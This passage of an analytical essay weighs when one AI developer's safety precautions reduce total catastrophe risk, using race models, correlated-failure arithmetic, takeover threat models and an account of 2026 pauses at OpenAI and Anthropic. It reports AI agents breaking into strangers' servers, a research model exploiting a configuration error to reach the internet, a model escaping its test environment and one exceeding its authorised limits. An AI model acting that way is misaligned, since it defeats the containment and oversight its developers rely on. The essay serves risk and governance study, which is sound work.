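That seems right for someone defending against a coalition that already exists. A developer deciding what to do beforehand also needs to ask whether the coalition could have formed around another model. A terrorist group could have, but a group of insiders with exclusive access could not. A coalition led by a particular misaligned AI could not have formed without that AI, although a different AI might lead one of its own. Ngo says that misuse and misalignment will look identical "except for the very first bit", but the value of acting alone depends largely on how the coalition begins.

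AI Impacts' *Misalignment and misuse* gives a contrasting example. Business owners hand their strategy to AI systems, which eventually use all the resources in the universe to run thriving companies. The systems' strange values prevail, but only because people such as Bob, one of the owners, knowingly let them. It is hard to say whether this is misalignment, misuse or an accident, but a developer that refused to sell Bob such a system would achieve little if a rival sold him one. Even an outcome that satisfies an AI's values can therefore have a high replacement share.

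In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) questions the emphasis on misaligned AI. He argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligent AI would confer, whether or not it escaped control, and worries that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If so, a developer would have to subtract the extra misuse its alignment work enables from the value of that work. The extra misuse would be small if attackers already had a rival model that was just as useful to them, but it could be considerable if the developer had the best model.

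### The rule about replaceable harm

The labels work as well as they do partly because most misuse is older than AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) measures marginal risk against a world without language models, but notes that loss of control has no such baseline. Criminals broke into computers before AI existed and can go back to doing it by hand, but loss of control can't happen without an AI system.

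A high replacement share does not excuse a careless developer. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could truthfully argue that its precautions would not have saved the worker, yet courts in some countries would hold all five liable. A developer whose model helps a poisoner may be liable in the same way, even if the poisoner could have used another model.

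With that limit, one rule can replace the argument's separate claims about misaligned models and malicious users. The value of a safeguard is the harm it prevents from the developer's own model, minus the part of that harm another model would cause instead. That part is small when nobody wanted the harm, as when a company's agent breaks into a stranger's servers, because the company did not choose the agent for that purpose. It is also small when someone wanted the harm but no other model available to them could cause it. It is large when someone who wants the harm could cause it almost as easily with a rival's model.

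## If a rival's model would cause the catastrophe anyway

Safeguards against misalignment usually have a low replacement share, meaning that rivals' models would cause little of the prevented harm anyway. But the share could be very high if a rival's model were nearly certain to cause a permanent catastrophe, because people can permanently lose control of AI only once.

Step 4 of the argument says that a developer that removes the misalignment risk from its own model makes everyone safer, whatever its rivals do. The most serious objection is that a rival's model would cause the catastrophe anyway. If any one misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything) would be fatal, the world is safe only if every developer that builds one aligns it, and one careful developer cannot protect anyone from a careless rival.

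Some people who worry about superintelligence agree that one developer's care is not enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race and avoiding extinction would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. It adds that Elon Musk has indicated he is in the race because he believes it would happen without him. A supporter of a treaty can still think one developer's care is worth having. Musk's reason goes further, because it assumes that the danger from everyone else is fixed.

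If the two risks are independent and the rival's model has a 90 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, a developer that cuts its own risk from 10 percent to 1 percent lowers the total by only 0.9 points, from 91 percent to 90.1 percent. The same cut lowered the total by 8.1 points when the rival's risk was 10 percent. The replacement share is now 90 percent, higher than in the misuse example, where six in ten attackers switched to an equally good substitute.

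If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a reduction of 0.9 percentage points would still save about 72 million lives in expectation. But it would hardly change the world's prospects, and a developer in that position should ask whether it could spend the money more usefully.

### How dangerous the rivals would have to be

Putting a rival's risk at 90 percent is a strong claim. Redwood Research's highest guess for a model just able to automate AI research is a 25 percent risk. At that level, it would take eight equally careless companies, with independent risks, to reach a combined 90 percent.

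One careless company could also create a total risk of about 90 percent by taking a 25 percent risk with each of eight successive models. The catastrophe would then come with the fourth model on average, so if the careful developer's own model didn't cause one, the world would usually have some time left. During that time, governments might step in or the rival might adopt better methods. The formula leaves out this benefit because it treats a catastrophe next year the same as one in ten years.

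Nobody knows q, the rival's risk, and the uncertainty favours caution. Suppose a developer is 80 percent confident that a rival's model is almost certain to cause a catastrophe (q = 99 percent), but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is much lower (q = 20 percent). If q were certainly 99 percent, cutting the developer's own risk from 10 percent to 1 percent would reduce the overall risk by 0.09 percentage points. Averaged over both possibilities, the reduction is 1.5 points, and about 95 percent of that comes from the less likely, more hopeful case. A developer can therefore be quite pessimistic about its rivals and still have good reason to reduce the risk from its own model.

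This averaging assumes that the developer's own model is equally risky whether or not the rival's model would cause a catastrophe. If the developer's model would be safe anyway whenever the rival's was, work to reduce its risk would achieve much less.

### When models fail for the same reason

Krueger raises this problem in a footnote to *Marginal risk is BS*. He writes that developers all use similar technology, and that the danger comes partly from not knowing whether it is safe. He compares this to a row of coins that all land heads if the first one does.

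In the extreme case, one developer's precautions do not reduce the total risk. Suppose each of two models has a 10 percent chance of causing a permanent catastrophe, and both would fail in exactly the same circumstances. The total risk is 10 percent, compared with 19 percent if the risks were independent. If one developer cuts its model's risk to 1 percent, the rival's model still fails in all the original circumstances, and the total stays at 10 percent.

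The table shows some cases in between. In each row, both models start with a 10 percent risk, and one developer cuts its model's risk to 1 percent by removing failures evenly across the circumstances where they would have happened.

| Chance that the rival's model fails, if the developer's own would have | Total risk before | Total risk after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 19% | 10.9% | 8.1 points |
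| 50% | 15% | 10.5% | 4.5 points |
| 90% | 11% | 10.1% | 0.9 points |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The saving in the third row is the same as for a rival with an independent risk of 90 percent, although this rival's risk is only 10 percent. A developer that is sure its rivals are fairly safe might therefore still gain little by fixing its own model, if the same flaw accounts for nearly all the danger in its model and theirs.

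Developers can end up in the second row without copying each other's mistakes. Suppose there is a one in five chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, every careless model has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it is easy, none does. Each careless model then has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but if one does, the chance that another would too is 50 percent.

Some evidence suggests that models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about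 13 percent for guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models from different companies also shared errors. If that pattern continues, the most capable models will also be the most alike in their mistakes.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found something similar in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical for human forecasters. Some of this correlation arises because he measures error by subtracting the actual outcome from each forecast. Two forecasters who always answered 50 percent would therefore have perfectly correlated errors.

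Jo (2026) warns in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than chance predicts, even if neither has influenced the other. That is a good reason not to attribute every shared error to shared training data. It doesn't make acting alone more useful, though, because a catastrophe that both models would cause is equally hard for one developer to prevent whether the models share a training method or just face the same hard problem.

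Wrong answers to exam questions are very different from misaligned aims. The break-ins of 2026 are more relevant, although faulty tests partly explain why they resemble each other.

Alignment methods are another reason to expect shared failures. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine seven methods and identify which of seven conditions could make each one fail. Three methods that developers can easily add to current training share almost all their weaknesses. These are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training, a version in which another AI gives the ratings, and a method in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail if, for example, a model learned early in training to deceive, or if judging an answer were about as hard as producing it.

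Dung and Mai study the layers of protection around one model. They note that ten methods that each fail 10 percent of the time would almost never all fail together if their failures were independent, but would all fail together 10 percent of the time if they shared the same weakness. Two developers who both rely on RLHF could share a weakness in this way. Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory, so it shows which failures could coincide but not how often they would.

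Telling rivals about a fix is also more valuable when their models share the flaw. In the extreme case, a developer that fixes its own model and keeps the fix private does not reduce the total risk. If it publishes the fix and the rival adopts it, the total risk falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. The same was true of misuse safeguards on two equally capable models.

### A race between three developers

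Krueger's post originally claimed that the marginal risk from one frontier developer should be only three to ten times lower than the total risk, because there are only three to ten such developers. A commenter disagreed and offered a simple model of a race among three developers. Each independently has an 80 percent chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone, and each is equally likely to be first. The first system determines the outcome. It has a 10 percent chance of being aligned well enough not to kill everyone, and if it is aligned, it also prevents any misaligned superintelligence from arising later.

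The chance that at least one developer builds such a system is 99.2 percent, so the chance of catastrophe is nine tenths of that, or 89.28 percent.

| Developers in the race | Chance that at least one builds superintelligence | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

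If one of the three withdraws, the chance of catastrophe falls by only 2.88 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. Large harms from AI can be overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each be enough alone. Krueger accepted the correction and agreed that his estimate works better when the risks are small, as in the earlier example of five developers at 1 percent each.

Each of the three developers in the model could truthfully say that its own participation adds less than three percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If all three withdrew, however, that chance would fall from 89.28 percent to zero. Krueger compares this kind of situation to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate, and each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. A sole developer facing such a high risk of extinction would have good selfish reasons to stop,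 so each developer continues because it expects the others to continue.

The comment considers only whether to enter the race. Its assumptions also make it possible to calculate what happens if a developer stays in and makes its system safer, a case the commenter did not work out. Suppose one developer raises its chance of alignment from 10 percent to 60 percent while the other two do nothing. Each developer has a 33.07 percent chance of being first (a third of 99.2 percent), so the chance of catastrophe is

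33.07% × (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 72.7%.

The developer's safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by 16.5 percentage points, nearly six times as much as withdrawing would. Going from 10 to 60 percent would be extraordinary, but even an improvement from 10 to 20 percent would lower the chance by 3.3 points, slightly more than withdrawing. These figures assume that the safety work does not make the developer less likely to finish first.

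They also depend on the first aligned system being able to stop later misaligned ones. If it can't, every misaligned superintelligence is fatal no matter when it arrives, and each careless developer poses an independent 72 percent risk.

| What one of the three developers does | Catastrophe if the first aligned system stops later ones | Catastrophe if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 97.8% |
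| Withdraws | 86.4% | 92.2% |
| Raises its chance of alignment to 60% | 72.7% | 94.7% |

In the last column, withdrawing is better than building a safer system, because a developer that stays in the race still has a 32 percent chance of causing the catastrophe itself and protects nobody from the others. Staying is better if the chance that an aligned system could stop the later ones is above about 16 percent. The case for a careful developer taking part in such a race therefore depends largely on its system's ability to stop later ones. If it does take part, it has reason to make its own system safe in both columns.

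### Whether a safe system could protect people from an unsafe one

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, argued in reply to the post on open-weight models that aligned models can defend people against uncontrolled ones and do research on capabilities and safety.

Defence changes the arithmetic for two developers considerably. Let d be the chance that, if one model is misaligned and the other is safe, the safe one can contain it. If both are misaligned, nothing contains them. When the developer cuts its own risk from p to p′, the total risk falls by

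(p − p′) × [(1 − d)(1 − q) + dq].

Without any defence (d = 0), this is the earlier formula. With perfect defence (d = 1), the developer's care matters only if the rival's model fails, because only then is a safe model needed. The table uses the hard case again, with a 90 percent risk from the rival and a developer that cuts its own risk from 10 percent to 1 percent.

| Chance that a safe model can contain an unsafe one | Total risk before | Total risk after | Saving |
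|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 90.1% | 0.9 points |
| 10% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 1.6 points |
| 25% | 70.5% | 67.8% | 2.7 points |
| 50% | 50% | 45.5% | 4.5 points |
| 100% | 9% | 0.9% | 8.1 points |

When the chance of containment is 50 percent, the developer's care lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4.5 percentage points, whatever the rival's risk is. When the chance is above 50 percent, the developer's care lowers the risk more if the rival is more careless.

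Defence also changes how shared flaws affect the total risk, which they lower without defence and raise with it. If two models each have a 10 percent chance of failing and any failure is fatal, the total risk is 19 percent when they fail independently and 10 percent when they always fail together. If a working model always stops a failing one, the risk is 1 percent when they fail independently but still 10 percent when they always fail together. A developer that hopes its models will protect people from a rival's should therefore avoid depending on the same alignment methods as the rival.

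The formula assumes that the two models are about equally capable. A safe model that is a year behind a misaligned one might be no use against it. Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model against OpenAI's agents is weak evidence on this point, since those agents were not trying to take over.

Several writers doubt that defence would work against a more determined opponent. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a defensive AI has to obey the law while a hostile one can ignore it. A defensive AI that worked like a police force could act only after a crime and only in its own country, and one that worked like an army might start a war by acting abroad. A hostile AI could steal money, hire people and spread to any server it could break into. The defender would have some advantages, such as public trust and the cooperation of the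 authorities.

The post also argues that if a hostile AI can win in any single area that is sufficient for a takeover, it doesn't matter how good the defences are elsewhere. If there are five such areas and the defence has an independent 90 percent chance of holding in each, it has only a 59 percent chance of holding in all five. At that level the developer's work in the hard case would still save 5.2 points, but if one of the five areas were indefensible, the saving would drop back to 0.9. The post rates biology as strongly favouring the attacker and concludes that people may face an existential threat even if someone has technically solved alignment.

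*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes a similar view of biology, because an engineered virus could spread before anyone developed a cure. It also expects attackers to have the advantage against power grids and other critical infrastructure, where software can go without security updates for years. It considers frequently updated software, such as Chrome, more resilient. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that relying on defensive technology "may be hopeless" if some future weapons are much easier to build than to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious and treats how to tip the balance towards defence as an open question. It warns that developing AI for defence may speed up the development of AI for attack.

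Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* describes a danger that would remain even if every developer succeeded in aligning its models. Herd expects the first very capable systems to follow their owners' orders. He argues that if many people own systems that can improve themselves, one owner will eventually order a system to hide, grow stronger and take over, and that whoever attacks first probably wins. He says Eli Tyre and Steve Byrnes have reached similar conclusions by different routes, and that Byrnes focuses on misaligned systems that might set off a nuclear war. Herd thinks people could survive for a while if only a handful of governments controlled self-improving systems.

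Commenters on Herd's post challenged the assumption that attackers have such a large advantage. One accepted it for biotechnology but was much less convinced that whoever goes first would win in every other field. Another argued that if the first attack wins, the first developer could presumably stop others from building such systems, which Herd thinks would be hard. Herd replied that stopping them could succeed and still be very difficult, and that the developer may put it off until it would be bloodier.

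Herd's scenario is mostly about people misusing obedient AI, so it doesn't show that work on misalignment is pointless. But it does suggest that a careful developer can't count on its aligned system to protect everyone else. One commenter expects the companies building such systems wouldn't try to block other companies' projects, because doing so would be risky, probably illegal and generally none of their business.

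### Safety methods that rivals can adopt

If a rival poses most of the risk, a small improvement in its model can reduce total risk more than a large improvement in one's own. In the hard case, lowering the rival's risk from 90 percent to 89 percent reduces the total by 0.9 points, as much as cutting the developer's own risk from 10 percent to 1 percent. A published method that cut the rival's risk by a tenth, to 81 percent, would reduce the total by 8.1 points.

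In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Shlegeris imagines an AI company that cares little about misalignment and where only ten employees take it seriously. If such a company is clearly in the lead, he thinks responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize safety research the leader can adopt over reducing the risks from their own models. If several companies are about level and some are irresponsible, he thinks the concerned employees at an irresponsible one should focus on preventing a catastrophe there and leave general research to people at other companies. His advice for the first case partly concedes the objection, since it accepts that working on its own model may not be the best use of a developer's effort when a careless rival is ahead.

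The methods would have to use little computing power and not hinder other employees. Shlegeris imagines the ten employees having about 3 percent of the company's computing power, and he expects the company to drop anything that makes other people's work harder. Some readers found even this optimistic. One commenter thought 0.3 percent was more realistic and said almost every useful measure makes someone's work harder, although he thought a small team could probably monitor a company's internal use of AI after the fact.

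An alignment method can spread if it is also commercially useful, as RLHF is. Dung and Mai describe RLHF as a default ingredient in many developers' training. It makes models more useful and less likely to insult customers, so companies have reason to use it whether or not they worry about catastrophe. It is harder to get rivals to adopt methods that make a model less capable. Dung and Mai think that some of the approaches with the fewest weaknesses would do this, and they doubt that private companies, afraid of falling behind, would use them.

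RLHF's success also means many developers now share its weaknesses. A developer that gives away a better method makes rivals' models safer, but if everyone relies on that method, a flaw in it could affect all their models at once. That would matter most if people were relying on at least one safe model to contain the others.

Sharing a method with a developer that publishes its weights achieves less than the formula suggests, because users can retrain the model. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* concludes that nobody can permanently align such a model against loss of control. When a Chinese company publishes its weights, q therefore also depends on many people outside the company.

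## When caution costs a developer its lead

In the model of a three-way race, a developer could make its system safer without becoming less likely to finish first. But safety work takes staff, computing power and sometimes months. The second main objection to the argument is that a careful developer who slows down may lose the lead to a careless one. The careful developer's system would be safer, but it might no longer be the one that matters most, and the world could be worse off.

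### A race that the first developer decides

Suppose, as in the three-way race, that the first developer to build very powerful AI settles the outcome for everyone. A careful developer has a 60 percent chance of being first, and its system would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. A careless rival has the other 40 percent, and its system would carry a 30 percent risk. The total risk is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%.

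The careful developer then finds a precaution that halves its own risk.

| What the careful developer does | Its chance of being first | Its own risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 10% | 18% |
| Takes the precaution, keeps its lead | 60% | 5% | 15% |
| Takes the precaution, loses some of its lead | 48% | 5% | 18% |
| Takes the precaution, loses more of its lead | 40% | 5% | 20% |
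| Stops work for good | 0% | none | 30% |

The precaution is worth taking as long as the developer's chance of being first stays above 48 percent, so the developer can give up a fifth of its original chance to halve its risk. Even a precaution that removed the risk completely would not be worth taking if it pushed the chance of being first below 40 percent.

In general, let w be the developer's chance of being first, and let p and q be its own risk and the rival's, as before. A precaution that changes w to w′ and p to p′ lowers the total risk if

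w′(q − p′) > w(q − p).

The difference q − p is how much safer the world is if the careful developer wins instead of its rival. A more careless rival makes winning more important, which leaves the careful developer less room for delay.

| Rival's risk | Total risk before | Saving if the precaution takes no time | Chance of being first at which the precaution stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3 points | 0% |
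| 15% | 12% | 3 points | 30% |
| 30% | 18% | 3 points | 48% |
| 50% | 26% | 3 points | 53% |
| 90% | 42% | 3 points | 56% |

The third column shows the original argument, which holds for any precaution that takes no time. The last column shows the objection. A developer facing a very reckless rival has good reason to take every quick precaution and to be wary of slow ones.

In this model, the careful developer's lead reduces the total risk only because that developer takes more precautions than its rival. If it skipped so many precautions to stay ahead that its own risk also reached 30 percent, the total risk would be 30 percent whoever won.

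The effect of a delay also depends on who overtakes the developer. The companies closest behind an American leader are mostly other American companies, while the best Chinese models trail by several months. A delay of a few weeks is therefore more likely to let another American company take the lead than a Chinese one. If the company that takes the lead poses the same 10 percent risk that the careful developer originally posed, the top row applies and no delay is too long.

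The objection also depends on the first system being decisive. If both developers eventually build very powerful AI, and each system poses its own risk regardless of which came first, the total risk is 37 percent, and the precaution lowers it to 33.5 percent however long it takes. Falling behind would lose the careful developer money but would not add to the total risk. A developer unsure whether the first system is decisive can weigh the two cases. If the precaution would cut its chance of being first to 40 percent, it adds 2 percentage points of risk if the first system decides everything and removes 3.5 if both systems matter. The precaution is then worth taking unless the chance that the first system decides everything is above about 64 percent.

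### Weeks and months

Many useful precautions barely slow a developer down. Cutting test agents off from the internet and building an alarm that stops a run when an agent contacts a stranger's server both take some engineering, but neither delays the next model for long. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says developers should seek the most risk reduction they can get "per unit of business pain". He cites Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse as a demanding safeguard that the company built while continuing to compete.

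Pauses do more to reduce a developer's chance of finishing first, and the size of the reduction depends on how predictable the race is. Suppose the gap between the two developers' finishing dates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 months, so that it will probably fall within a year of the forecast. A 60 percent chance of being first then corresponds to an expected lead of about three months. If the precaution takes six weeks, the chance drops to 55.5 percent and the total risk falls from 18 percent to 16.1 percent. The precaution would reduce total risk as long as the delay was shorter than about three and a half months.

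If the standard deviation is only three months, the same 60 percent chance corresponds to an expected lead of about three weeks. A six-week precaution then cuts that chance to 42 percent and raises the total risk to 19.5 percent. In this case, any precaution that takes longer than four weeks increases the total risk. These figures are invented, but they suggest that people who are very unsure when powerful AI will arrive should worry less about a delay of a few weeks than people who expect a close race.

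A developer that refuses to deploy a finished model loses revenue and perhaps customers, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one. It therefore loses less ground to rivals than it would by halting training. However, refusing to deploy does not reduce the risk from internal use, which was the risk that mattered at Hugging Face.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

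Anthropic's earlier safety policies implied that it would stop training or deploying more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and gave three reasons in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's tests could not show clearly when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. The political climate had also turned against regulation, so governments were unlikely to act if a model crossed a threshold. Finally, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that protecting a model's weights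 from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

These reasons explain why the promise would have been hard to keep and why keeping it might not have persuaded anyone else, but they are not quite the lost-lead objection. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting and was giving his own views, makes the stronger claim that it would usually be a mistake for a responsible developer to slow down when others won't, even if it could.

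He thinks that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, so he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player would hold back if it could trust the others to do the same. He also expects that a pause without convincing evidence of danger would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. Finally, he argues that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a joint slowdown, so a company that falls behind also loses influence over any such agreement.

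Another of Karnofsky's arguments would apply even if Anthropic had no rivals. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop. He says this created enormous pressure to judge that models had not crossed it. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure. A promise to pause can therefore make a developer's risk assessments less honest.

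Before the rewrite, METR, which developed such policies with Karnofsky in 2023, had already suggested a clause that could excuse a company from its promises because of its rivals. The company could carry on if it believed that the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and it had tried every other way to prevent that risk. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this clause relied too much on tests revealing danger clearly.

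He says that pausing alone could be right in some plausible future circumstances, depending on the evidence of danger and the state of politics. He says he has described these circumstances in a private document, but he is not confident that he could write them into a binding rule.

His argument against promising to pause is stronger than his argument against pausing. In the worked example, the right choice depended on the rival's risk, the length of the delay and whether the first system would be decisive. A company cannot know any of these years ahead, which is a good reason not to decide in advance but a much weaker reason to expect that pausing will usually be the wrong choice.

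### Who counts as the careful developer

Critics reply that any developer can use this reasoning to its own advantage by casting itself as careful and its rivals as careless. Elon Musk reportedly joined the race for the same kind of reason, that it would happen without him.

Developers that overestimate the risk from their rivals can leave everyone less safe, even if they are all sincere. Suppose that two developers are equally likely to be first and each poses a 10 percent risk, but each believes the other poses 30 percent. Each considers a precaution that would halve its own risk but, if taken alone, reduce its chance of being first to 35 percent. By its own estimate, each would raise the total risk from 20 percent to 21.25 percent by taking the precaution, so both refuse and the true risk stays at 10 percent. If one had taken the precaution alone, the true risk would have fallen to 8.25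 percent. If both had, it would have fallen to 5 percent, and they would still have been equally likely to be first.

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models this kind of pressure with game theory. Several teams compete to build a decisive first AI, and each can take fewer safety precautions to improve its chances. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so can telling the teams more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to neglect safety. The model is theoretical, and it assumes that teams choose their level of safety only once and that no government intervenes.

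That result bears on OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. It gives figures on the company's progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help establish a shared measure of progress. If the result holds, publishing capabilities could make rivals race faster. But OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Information about rivals' precautions could slow them down, since two developers who wrongly believed each other careless would learn that they were mistaken.

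Critics also suspect that a developer who holds back achieves more than Karnofsky expects. Some readers of his post replied that developers help create political will, so a leading company that said loudly that a pause was possible and desirable would make one more likely. Another commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. If a developer drops its promises when they become hard to keep, rivals will put less weight on the next one.

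A pause can also produce security findings that help others. OpenAI used a halt in September to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found an exploitable flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much popular web software relies on. Brotli's maintainers have since released updated versions, which make everyone who installs them safer, including OpenAI's rivals.

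### The pauses of 2026

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe a policy like Anthropic's would lead any frontier company to unilaterally slow down significantly. Within the year, two frontier companies had slowed down by some weeks.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused training of Astra, its next model, for more than two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It moved researchers and computing power to alignment and monitoring. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that no single event had prompted the decision. He cited models improving faster than his researchers had expected and several observations of misalignment of varying degrees. Astra might also have reached the level of hacking ability at which the company's safety policy requires protections during development, so the policy was at least partly responsible for the slowdown. *OpenAI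 Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the pause to the model that had escaped its test environment in July.

In September, OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint.

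At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer for a new flagship.

Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that a longer delay followed, with the company postponing pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei said the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had forced it. When a new model advances the frontier,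 Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable.

| Developer | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos | About four months |
| OpenAI | Training of Astra, in August | More than two weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models, in September | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
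| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days |

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the Tech Trenches blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check when pretraining begins, and that the company alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Anthropic had already listed the delay as a risk to investors in the October prospectus for its stock market listing. The post accepts that the company probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, with new models in September and November.

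Outside evaluators could address part of this criticism. Anthropic says it has given some of them access similar to an employee's, and people with that access could see whether a training run had started. They would find it harder to check compliance with the 14-day rule, which exempts work on alignment and security, because the same experiment can serve both safety and capabilities.

The effect of these delays on a developer's lead is also hard to measure. Amodei wrote in October that holding Mythos back had probably given up much of a several-month lead. METR found that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, describes the finding and the doubts about it, which stem partly from how much Anthropic removed from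 the public version. If the finding is correct, each week of delay now forgoes about twice as much progress as before. But a developer that is speeding up may also be better able to delay without losing its lead, if its rivals are not speeding up as much.

OpenAI's experience suggests that carelessness can also slow a developer down. Its two halts lasted more than three weeks in total, and both followed containment failures that it could have prevented with less disruption. Altman says the August pause had wider causes, so better sandboxes might not have avoided it entirely. But a developer that isolates its agents properly in June may have less reason to stop training in September, in which case the precaution protects its lead.

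### What rivals did in the meantime

OpenAI remained competitive. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities and trailed it by three points on the Artificial Analysis index. By then, Google had released two new models and Alibaba had released Qwen4 Max.

Chinese developers, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi, released 16 models in a single month while Amodei was urging restraint, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. An engineer who worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models rejected pacing because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. Moonshot had also closed a funding round that valued it at about 50 billion dollars, and DeepSeek was close to raising 12 billion.

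Karnofsky's prediction that rivals would see a pause as an opportunity looks right, but the effect on the race is less clear. In late November the best Chinese model was still well behind Fable 5.2, so a few weeks of American caution had not put a Chinese lab in the lead. This evidence is early, because Anthropic's delayed model will not appear until 2027 and the models released this autumn came largely from work that began before the pauses.

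Chinese officials and state media mostly saw the American calls for caution as a tactic. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that leading labs must improve their models more slowly. He also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In the worked example, the two requests fit together because chip controls increase the careful developer's chance of being first, and a slowdown gives up some of that chance to improve safety.

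To a rival, calling for a slowdown while trying to stay ahead looks like a bid to win. China Daily called Altman and Musk's support for a slowdown a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) argued that the same American companies were accelerating on computing power, new models and stock market listings. The charge is partly fair, since Amodei openly wants the United States to stay ahead, but that doesn't mean the danger is invented. Amodei most wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, and China's own updated safety framework, published on 14 September, warns that AI shows a tendency towards it.

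In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei still calls halting AI "infeasible and undesirable", but he wants Congress to require every frontier developer to assess its risks, accept outside testing and observe a speed limit on self-improvement. According to Tech Trenches, the proposed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. OpenAI's statement of the same day also asks for shared standards, so that developers do not fall behind for being more cautious. OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost".

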